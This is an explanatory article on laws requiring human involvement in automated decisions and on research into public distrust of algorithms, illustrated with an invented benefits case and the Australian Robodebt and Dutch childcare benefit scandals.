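# Public distrust of algorithms and the laws that require a human in automated decisions

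## What is a human-in-the-loop rule?

A human-in-the-loop rule is a legal rule that allows an organization to use an algorithm to decide about people only if a human takes part in the individual decisions. The algorithm, which makes or largely determines the decision, may be simple arithmetic on a claimant's income or a statistical model trained on thousands of old cases. Legislators have written such rules since a French law of 1978. The best known today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". There are many others. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that deal with public agencies. One of Green's examples is Canada, which requires a human to make the final decision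 when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Supporters of these rules expect the human to catch mistakes and the public to trust the decisions more, but a rule can achieve either without the other.

### A refused claim

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A woman applies to a benefits office for help with her rent. The office uses a program that compares each claim with tax records, and it recommends refusal because her recorded income is above the limit. That income includes a single payment of back pay that a former employer had owed her for months, and without it she qualifies. A letter in her file explains this, but the program does not read letters. Her country's law requires an official to sign a refusal before it takes effect. The official who receives her case sees the recommendation on the screen, can open her file with one click, and has a long queue of other claims.

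The official may open the file and find the letter, or she may sign off on the algorithm's output without examining the case, which critics of these rules call rubber-stamping.

### Where the human can stand

The office could have given its official a different job. She could decide each claim herself, reading the file and treating the program's output as advice. She could approve or reject a refusal that the program has drafted, as in the case above. She could step in only when a claimant appeals against a refusal that the program has sent. Or she could monitor the whole system instead of individual claims, checking how many refusals it issues each week and whether one district gets far more of them than another, with the power to change the income test or switch the program off.

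Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these jobs by whether the process can produce a decision without the human. If a refusal cannot go out until an official signs it, the official is a "gate", and they count her as in the loop however routine the signature is. If the letter goes out unless somebody stops it, the human is a "switch" and is on the loop. A small software change can turn a gate into a switch. If the office let refusals go out after 48 hours unless an official objected, the same official would become a switch.

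Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as someone involved in "a single, particular decision". They chose this definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think. An official who handles individual cases is concrete and identifiable, which makes her an easy target for regulation. Their definition is a little wider than Baum and Laux's, since it includes the official with the 48-hour veto. It also includes the official who rubber-stamps decisions. Green likewise limits human oversight to judgment exercised when the algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. All of these definitions exclude a manager who only watches the weekly totals.

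British law makes much the same distinction. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". To meet this legal standard, the human must be able to understand, question and change the outcome. The human must also step in before the organization applies the decision to the person, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. Spot checks are not enough, because no human reviews the claims outside the sample, and designing the program does not count as meaningful involvement either.

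The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes "human involvement", which comes before the decision, from "human intervention", which a person can demand after a solely automated one. A British benefits office that used a program to refuse claims without human involvement would have to provide a human to any claimant who asked. The office could then use the algorithm only if a human was ready to take up individual cases, so it is reasonable to call this requirement for appeals a human-in-the-loop rule too, and to call the official a "reviewer" at either stage.

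Whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision is meant. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator, which has no human in the loop if its task is to move between floors, because the elevator operators are gone, but does have one if the task includes choosing the floor, because the passenger does that. The same ambiguity arises at the benefits office. Suppose that an earlier program had selected this woman's claim for an income check and let her neighbor's through without one, and that no official had signed off on that step. Crootof and colleagues, following the legal scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, see a potential loophole of this kind in Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to the final decision and can miss the automated steps that led up to it.

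### Trust, and two ways of misjudging a machine

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves that reliance. The claimant trusts the office if she accepts the refusal because she believes somebody checked it. The office is trustworthy if somebody did check it, carefully enough to catch mistakes like this one. Researchers can measure trust by asking claimants or watching who appeals, but to measure trustworthiness they have to review the files and work out which decisions were right.

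Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that people who trust a system because a human oversees it have misplaced their trust if the oversight does not work, and may be harmed as a result. In the benefits office, the harm would be that the woman never appeals. Distrust can also be misplaced, as when a claimant spends months fighting a correct refusal through every stage without gaining anything.

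Officials can also misjudge the program in either direction. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when one knows the algorithm is more accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people do this even at a material cost to themselves. Suppose the office has tested its program and told the staff that it calculates rent allowances more accurately than they do. An official who accepts this but still replaces the program's figure with her own shows algorithm aversion.

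Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output too readily and check it too little. An official shows it if she sees the word "refuse", assumes that the program got the income right, and signs without opening the employer's letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a form in which people overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. This would have happened if the program had recommended payment but left out a supplement for the woman's child, and the official hadn't noticed.

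Officials can also rubber-stamp a computer's errors for reasons other than faith in the computer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two real cases similar to the invented one. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a program compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many approved them without checking them properly, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

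Algorithm aversion and automation bias are opposite errors, but the same group of people can show both. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people from the United States Military Academy and members of the general public received algorithmic advice that was sometimes wrong. The study counted rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion and following incorrect advice as automation bias. Aversion was about 45 percent in both groups, while automation bias was 9 percent in one and 4 percent in the other. This is a narrow measure, since people may reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its source, and an experiment does not reproduce the conditions in which officials review cases. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that reviewers usually err by following the algorithm.

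Lawmakers can write a rule against either error. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses automation bias. Its provision on human oversight, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The provision starts to apply on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Laux discusses a further clause that the European Parliament proposed while the Act was a draft, which said that humans should not interfere where this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" of the system. That clause would have prohibited unhelpful overrides, including those that come from algorithm aversion, but it is not in the final text. Laux and Ruschemeier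 (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they find little in the legislative history to explain the choice. An official who is warned only about trusting the program too much could start to overrule it where it is right.

### Protection and reassurance

The protective effect of a human-in-the-loop rule is the reduction in wrong or unfair decisions from the human's participation. The reassurance effect is the increase in people's trust or acceptance when they know a human takes part. Either effect can occur without the other, because protection depends on what the official does with the file, while reassurance depends on what the claimant hears about the official. A claimant can be reassured even if the official never opened the file.

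In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, gives readers a choice between two imaginary hospitals that draw up treatment plans with a program called DocBot. One hospital uses the plans as they are, and in the other, doctors review them and can change them. If DocBot diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and the doctors 80 percent, it is unclear how often the doctors would know when to overrule it, so the hospital with the doctors may not be safer, even though it sounds safer.

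When a program is usually right, an official who reviews its decisions reduces errors only if she rarely overturns correct ones. Suppose the benefits program is right 90 percent of the time, so that it gets 10 of 100 claims wrong. If the official corrects 4 of those errors, 6 remain. If she also overturns 2 of the 90 correct decisions, the total is 8. If she overturns 6 of them, it is 12, which is worse than the program alone. If the program is right in a share *p* of cases, and the official corrects a share *c* of its errors but overturns a share *s* of its correct decisions, she reduces errors only if (1 − *p*) × *c* is greater than *p* × *s*. With *p* at 90 percent and *c* at 40 percent, she must overturn less than about 4 percent of the correct decisions. If the program is right 99 percent of the time and *c* stays the same, the limit is about 0.4 percent. This count treats a wrongful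 refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad, but few people would do so when someone's home is at stake. Rescuing several wrongly refused claimants may justify a few mistaken payments.

The benefits office can combine the two effects in four ways.

| | Claimants feel reassured | Claimants do not feel reassured |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer wrong decisions** | The official reads the files and corrects the program's mistakes. Each decision letter names her and explains what she checked. | The official does the same careful work, but the letters are printouts that mention nobody, and claimants assume that a machine decided. |
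| **No fewer wrong decisions** | The official signs without opening the files. Each letter carries her name and a line about a personal review. | The official signs without opening the files, and claimants know it, because a local newspaper has reported how many refusals she signs in an hour. |

Critics worry most that these rules reassure people without protecting them. Green argues that human oversight policies give "a false sense of security" in adopting algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto junior staff. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI developers, who offer a human in the loop as an assurance while too few people examine what the oversight consists of. In the benefits office, such a rule could be worse than having none. A woman who gets a refusal from a machine may well appeal, but if she reads in the letter that an officer has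 personally reviewed her claim, she may give up and leave the mistake about her back pay uncorrected.

People pay less attention when a rule protects someone without reassuring them. The woman still gets her rent money, but the office loses her confidence. She may appeal a later decision that is correct, or not apply the next time she qualifies.

A rule with neither effect still costs an official's salary and delays every claim, but it could serve another purpose. Crootof and colleagues list roles for the human beyond correcting errors, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it concerns and taking responsibility for it. For example, a claimant may want someone to take responsibility for a refusal even if that person would also have refused her claim.

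## Why do people distrust automated decisions?

Some people distrust an automated decision because they expect it to be wrong, while others would object to a machine making it even if they knew it was right. If a program refuses a woman's rent claim, she may object for both reasons, but a more accurate program would address only her worry about mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the subject back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple formulas made better forecasts than experts. The experts were skeptical, but decades passed before anyone tested this kind of distrust in experiments.

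### Mistakes count for more when a machine makes them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the phenomenon its name. In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read about real former applicants and forecast how well each had done, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same information. The researchers first divided the participants at random into four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

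People's errors in the admissions task were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's, but those who had watched the model work were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people without practice and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. People's confidence in themselves differed less, averaging 2.70 without practice and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. The same aversion appeared when people ranked American states by airline traffic, but it was weaker, perhaps because their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

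This may partly reflect people's attachment to their own judgment. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI*, a June 2026 review of economic experiments, describes work by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants made too little use of both human and AI helpers, even when the helpers were demonstrably better. But attachment cannot be the whole explanation. In another study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

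Irlenbusch also cites a 2021 experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which experience had the opposite effect. People who got feedback on their own forecasts and an algorithm's became less averse to the algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, since many of the would-be admissions officers could also compare their forecasts with the algorithm's. Longer experience might explain the difference.

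Someone who claims a benefit is more likely to hear of a single failure, in her own case or in the newspaper, than to see 15 decisions with the correct answers beside them. If the finding applies to benefit decisions, a wrongful refusal by a program would damage trust more than the same refusal by an official, but these experiments did not test that.

A follow-up paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. A benefits office could win over reluctant officials this way. Claimants, who have no control over the output, would need some other reason to accept it.

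### The fear of being treated as average

The program in the benefits office refused the woman's claim because it could not read a letter about her back pay. Many people expect algorithms to miss this kind of information.

In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge published a series of experiments on medical care. In one, they offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment. Forty percent of those who expected a doctor signed up, compared with about 26 percent of those who expected a computer, though both groups were told that the provider had been right in 82 to 85 percent of past cases. The researchers traced the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", people's belief that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when people were choosing for somebody else, and when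 the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision. Bonezzi said in an NYU Stern summary that building trust would depend partly on having physicians check and approve the AI's advice.

Pezzo and Beckstead questioned how much this belief influences patients. They reanalyzed the data and pointed out that participants preferred the computer when they knew it was more accurate than the doctor. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had only claimed that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that people weigh this resistance against other considerations. Both accounts imply that patients can come to prefer a computer if its record is good enough.

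Employees have a similar objection. In 2020, David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon reported four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654. People thought a personnel decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a human made the same decision. They assumed that the algorithm had left out anything that can't be expressed in numbers, so its decision was based on poorer information.

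Individual attention is not always welcome, though. Irlenbusch reviews a field experiment by Avery and colleagues on recruitment for technology jobs. Telling applicants that AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed the application by about 30 percentage points relative to men. In an experiment by Pethig and Kroenung, women were more likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative was a male evaluator. Someone who expects a human to judge her unfairly has reason to prefer being treated like everyone else. But in a 2026 experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, AI involvement in hiring discouraged applicants, especially less competitive women.

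### Being reduced to a number

People who accept that an algorithm is accurate can still find it insulting. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people to judge invented cases in which a computer had made a decision about, for example, a loan or a promotion. One participant complained that the system was reducing a human being to a percentage, a remark the researchers used in their title. They also tested whether some styles of explanation made the decisions seem fairer. No style was best, and the style mattered mainly when participants could compare several. The laboratory study involved only 19 people, so it is better evidence of what people object to than of how many object.

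Research on procedural justice helps explain why a correct result may not satisfy people. In a 1988 book that set out the field, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people judge a decision by how the authority treated them as well as by what they got. Among other things, people want a chance to tell their side to somebody who listens. Such a hearing may change the official's mind, but Lind and Tyler thought that people also take it as a sign that the authority respects them and counts them as full members of the community.

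Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated these two motives in a 1990 experiment with 179 students who had to work toward a target. Some students could give their opinion before the researchers set the target, some only afterward, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never gave an opinion.

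Claimants may also have practical reasons for wanting a human. In-Mind mentions studies in which people thought a human would be easier to communicate with and perhaps to persuade. Claimants may also expect, sometimes too optimistically, that a human will explain the decision. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people see a medical algorithm as a black box but overrate how well they understand human medical decisions. Explaining the algorithm does not always help. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, reviewed by Irlenbusch, learning how an algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it.

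### Machines as moral judges

In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. This aversion came partly from a belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel, and it persisted even when the machines' decisions had good outcomes. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce it by limiting the machine to an advisory role and by presenting it as more expert. Some of their attempts showed promise, but they concluded that the aversion is hard to eliminate.

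*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) fits these results. It distinguishes performance trust, which is confidence that a system works, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. For example, autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral, and a better targeting system would not change that.

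People do not always act on this distrust. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgments about as much after advice from either. Irlenbusch reviews two experiments by Hüholt and Szech in which people faced moral choices with real donations at stake and handed them over to an AI more often than to another human. Irlenbusch attributes this to the chance to offload responsibility onto the AI. An agency might like a program because it offers that chance, and a claimant might object to it for the same reason.

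### When people prefer the algorithm

None of this adds up to a general preference for humans. Logg and colleagues showed 202 people a photograph and asked them to guess the weight of the person in it. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise the guess. Some believed that the advice came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward it:

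weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who started at 143 pounds and moved to 153 would score 50 percent. The average was 45 percent for advice from the algorithm and 30 percent for advice from people, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In forecasts of songs' chart positions, the figures were 37 and 21 percent, and in guesses about whether one stranger would be attracted to another, they were 38 and 26 percent. When people could choose their adviser, 75 percent took the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to favor human advice, by 14 points.

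The findings conflict less with the 2015 experiments than the two papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in those experiments, who had not seen the model make mistakes, chose the model more often than the human.

However, the participants who guessed a stranger's weight kept the final say and had little at stake, while a claimant has no say and may lose her benefit and even her home. The participants were also comparing the algorithm with anonymous amateurs, whereas a claimant compares the program with a trained official.

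### Task, stakes and position

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They found that people prefer AI when they believe both that it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. On average, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations otherwise. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

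In a survey experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025, *Trust in artificial intelligence*) described decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring, transportation and investments, and randomly varied whether a human took part or an AI system supported the decision. People found the decisions with a human more trustworthy in every field except investments. A good understanding of AI or low concern about privacy could weaken this preference. The exception for investments is consistent with an experiment by Germann and Merkle, reviewed by Irlenbusch, in which investors cared more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them.

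People also distrust algorithms more when the stakes are high. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a modest average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. Valenzuela's business school, Esade, published an article of the same title in which Valenzuela names transportation, law and social welfare as high-stakes fields where responses are most negative. This suggests that benefits offices and courts will face more distrust than most. The details are less certain, since the two large reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated robots more than intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses of all.

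Expertise makes people less willing to take an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals relied on it less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Pride may be part of the reason, but Irlenbusch cites research by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to algorithms because they felt more accountable for the consequences of bad advice. Time pressure can have the opposite effect. In an experiment by Jung and Seiter, it made people less sure of their own forecasts and more willing to rely on the algorithm. An official with a long queue of claims may therefore be more willing to follow the program than her training would suggest.

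Distrust may also depend on whether people are deciding for themselves or for others. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* mentions Castel and colleagues' suggestion that people were deciding for others in the experiments that found appreciation of algorithms and for themselves in those that found aversion. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the medical experiments, in which resistance disappeared when people chose for somebody else. If it is right, an official could be comfortable with a program that she would not want to decide her own claim.

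Even for the same task, some people prefer a human decision-maker and others prefer an algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally between the two across diverse settings. Information about the algorithm persuaded a significant number of people to favor it, but did not sway a significant number of others.

### Has daily use weakened the distrust?

Distrust of automated decisions has probably declined where it concerns competence. Zehnle and colleagues found that people's responses to AI became less negative over two decades of experiments, particularly their judgments of its performance, and that the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Esade places much of the decline after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may have exaggerated it.

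A trend across studies does not necessarily mean that people have changed their minds, because later studies may have asked about different systems and tasks. Surveys of users do not settle this either. GKI's *Trust may be the key to the spread of artificial intelligence* reports that frequent users in Hungary trust AI more, but people who trust it presumably also use it more.

Simply knowing that they are dealing with an AI can still put people off. Irlenbusch describes a 2026 field experiment by Xu and colleagues on a truck-sharing platform, where drivers' response rates fell by 11 percent when a voice chatbot said at the start of the conversation that it was an AI. People could also still be averse to algorithms in law and social welfare, where they have been most negative, even if average aversion across all areas is near zero.

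### Which objections could a reviewer answer?

Better accuracy would resolve the worry about mistakes, but perhaps only if it made them very rare. In the airline task, people turned away from a model with about half their own error, so a lower error rate may do little to reassure people who still see the model make mistakes. A human reviewer could catch some of these mistakes before a decision goes out, but wouldn't be needed for this if the program made none.

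People who fear being treated as average are also partly worried about accuracy. The employees in the 2020 experiments assumed that the algorithm had used poor information. A program that could read the employer's letter would have approved the woman's rent and resolved her objection without an official's help. When a case depends on something the program's designers did not foresee, the obvious remedy is a reviewer who opens the file and asks questions.

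Greater accuracy won't satisfy people who want a hearing or who think machines shouldn't judge people. A human reviewer could in principle answer both objections by listening to the claimant and then making up her own mind, but the claimant may not be able to tell whether the reviewer did so. The students who gave their opinion too late still thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, so claimants may feel better after talking to an official who has already refused their claim.

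Some distrust would remain even if the program were accurate and its human reviewer conscientious. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical health insurer that uses a program to predict illness and charges people more if their predicted risk is high. Even if independent agencies had certified the program, a customer could reasonably distrust it, because the insurer makes money by overestimating the risk. A reviewer employed by the insurer would not remove that incentive.

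## Is the distrust aimed at the algorithm or at the institution using it?

Putting a human into the decision should reassure people who mainly distrust machines, but it may not reassure those who, like the health insurer's customer, mainly distrust the organization that runs the machine, because the reviewer works for that organization. People have also distrusted human decision-makers, which is partly why governments began to decide by calculation.

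### Numbers as a cure for distrust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that the social sciences took up numbers partly because outsiders would not accept expert judgment. He thought this pressure mattered at least as much as the wish to imitate physics, which social scientists had usually assumed was the reason. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates the thesis and describes the insistence on impersonal rules as a response to distrust within a discipline and in the society around it.

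One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defenses. From 1936 the law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. The early calculations were loose, and the congressmen who checked them rarely minded, since they wanted projects for their own districts. But electric utilities and railroads stood to lose business to public dams and canals, so they sent representatives to the hearings to attack the figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought the Corps for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently, and their results conflicted. To avoid more such fights, the government moved toward uniform methods, and the agencies gave up some of their freedom in planning.

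American accountants lost a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders said that a professional should interpret the figures, because figures alone could mislead investors. Regulators, who feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, largely won. Porter concludes that a profession that must calculate by fixed rules is usually a weak one. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, points to high-energy physicists as the opposite case, since they know and trust each other well enough to rely on personal assessments of one another's work.

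The program in the benefits office is part of this history. Green notes that governments adopt algorithms to cut costs, make decisions more consistent, and replace biased human decisions with "objective" ones. A rule that requires a human in the loop brings back the personal judgment that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

Porter's cases do not show that the general public wanted officials to calculate, because the people who distrusted the Army Corps of Engineers were mostly companies, politicians and a rival agency. They could cross-examine the engineers about their sampling methods and interest rates, whereas someone who gets a refusal letter cannot cross-examine a program. A person could accept official decisions based on calculations that are open to this kind of questioning and still object to an algorithm that nobody outside the office can inspect.

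### Equal rules and individual cases

Claimants can distrust an official for using her judgment and also for refusing to use it. The political scientist Michael Lipsky described this problem in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), about the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to individuals. As Green summarizes it, these workers must treat everyone equally by following rules but also respond to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.

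Suppose an official ignores the back pay in the woman's rent claim and approves the claim. The decision is fair to her. But if another official refuses a neighbor who received the same kind of payment, the neighbor has a good complaint. The office could prevent this unequal treatment only by taking the choice away from both officials.

Members of the public see both advantages and drawbacks in using AI to make decisions about people. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about uses of AI that included assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. Thirty-nine percent thought AI would be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate against some groups, and 14 percent thought it would be more likely to. But 60 percent worried that it would be less able to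 take account of individual circumstances.

### Trusting people and trusting systems

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust in people from trust in systems in a book published in German in 1968. People trust a person because of what they know about her, but they trust money because it has worked so far and everyone else accepts it, even if they know no one at the central bank. Luhmann thought that trusting a system ultimately means trusting its internal controls, which outsiders can rarely check. Piotr Sztompka later developed a related idea called institutionalized distrust.

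Most claimants have never met the official who decides their claim. Even before the office bought a program, they relied on a system, trusting that the office had trained its staff, that somebody audited the files and that a tribunal would hear appeals. On Luhmann's account, people would judge a new program largely by what they already think of the office. A wrong refusal would do limited damage to their trust if the office corrected it on appeal, but news that the office had ignored thousands of complaints would do much more. A letter that names a human reviewer may seem to invite the claimant to trust that person, but the claimant knows nothing about the reviewer either.

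### Unease about AI and opposition to automated decisions

Many surveys measure general attitudes toward AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the growing use of AI in daily life, and half were more concerned than excited, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study and found 46 percent willing to trust AI systems. In a Eurobarometer survey published by the European Commission the same year, more than 60 percent of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84 percent said workplace AI needed careful management. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll of more than 2,000 adults in Britain, in which 41 percent considered AI dangerous and thought the public sector should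 not use it at all.

A person who worries about fake videos or job losses would count as concerned in most of these surveys, whatever she thought about a computer deciding her rent claim. Questions about particular decisions show more clearly what people think of automating them. In December 2022 Pew asked 11,004 Americans about AI in hiring. Forty-one percent opposed letting it review job applications, and 28 percent were in favor. Seventy-one percent opposed letting it make the final hiring decision, and 7 percent were in favor.

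In the British survey, 63 percent were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. The researchers told participants that AI may decide faster and more accurately than people but that nobody may be able to explain how, then asked what mattered most. Thirty-seven percent said humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, and only 8 percent put accuracy ahead of explanation. Many more people would accept a human at a later stage. When Ada Lovelace Institute researchers asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 65 percent chose a procedure for appealing its decisions. *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?*, a summary by NatCen, whose panel supplied the participants, describes this as an appeal "to a human". People could choose as many options as they liked, so not all of the 65 percent would insist on it. Even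 more people, 72 percent, chose laws and regulation.

People may want a human to make decisions without expecting that one will. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports a 2025 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. The survey asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, including keeping human oversight and final decision-making authority in critical areas. Thirty-seven percent were confident of this (a score of 6 or more) and 36 percent were not. More people expected better-tailored services (43 percent) and lower costs (42 percent), while fewer expected fair treatment (35 percent) or protection of personal information (32 percent).

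People who reject an AI decision-maker may not want an official either. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like communities to make decisions. Only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them, and only 8.4 percent wanted another human to. Almost half, 49.7 percent, preferred to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Someone applying for a benefit doesn't have that option, because she cannot rule on her own claim. The participants were online volunteers, two-thirds of them under 35, and the organization says its survey is not a representative poll.

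The Collective Intelligence Project's survey results are mixed on decisions closer to those a benefits office makes. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that almost 40 percent of participants thought an AI would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31 percent thought a person would. But 70.6 percent said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* covers an earlier round, in which 94 percent of those who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it made an error. Many people seem comfortable with AI as long as someone can overrule it.

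### Robodebt

Rubber-stamping by staff was only one part of what went wrong in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Australia based each fortnight's benefits on what a person had earned in that fortnight, but the tax data showed income for the whole year. The scheme's central calculation, income averaging, divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

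Suppose a man was on benefits from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then earned A$26,000 in a job from January to June. He correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging his earnings over the whole year would give him A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those on benefits, so it would look as if he had hidden income and owed money.

Officials had used averaging before. According to BTW Media, the scale changed, the process moved online, and the agency now expected recipients to find old pay records to disprove the debt. If they did not, the agency could rely on the average. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that automation let the agency do in a week what had taken it a year.

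Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than half a million people, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. SBS's *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the government wrongly took A$721 million from about 381,000 people. Critics had loudly attacked the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The official inquiry, quoted by SBS, found that those in charge chose "to double down" and attacked people who complained in the media.

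That inquiry, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, put most of the blame on ministers and public servants. In the preface to the report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes remarks on how little interest there was in whether the scheme was legal and how far public servants went to please ministers who wanted savings. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) connects the scheme to the politics of the "welfare cop", a minister's promise to be tough on people who claimed too much.

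The inquiry also criticized the automation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its view that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. A lawyer quoted in the same article says the report's basic message is that there should have been a human in the loop. The recommendations give little support to that summary. Of the 57 made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), two deal directly with automated decisions, while thirteen concern government lawyers and their advice. One of the two asks the government to consider a legal framework with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published algorithms, and the other asks it to consider a body to audit automated systems. Neither would require an official to approve each decision.

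The program's arithmetic was correct, but the government had chosen the wrong thing for it to calculate. Automation made an unlawful policy much faster and cheaper to carry out. A conscientious reviewer could have stopped individual debts by asking for payslips, but she would have been refusing to apply the policy.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. The OECD says an AI system led to false accusations against 26,000 families because it disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or a migrant background.

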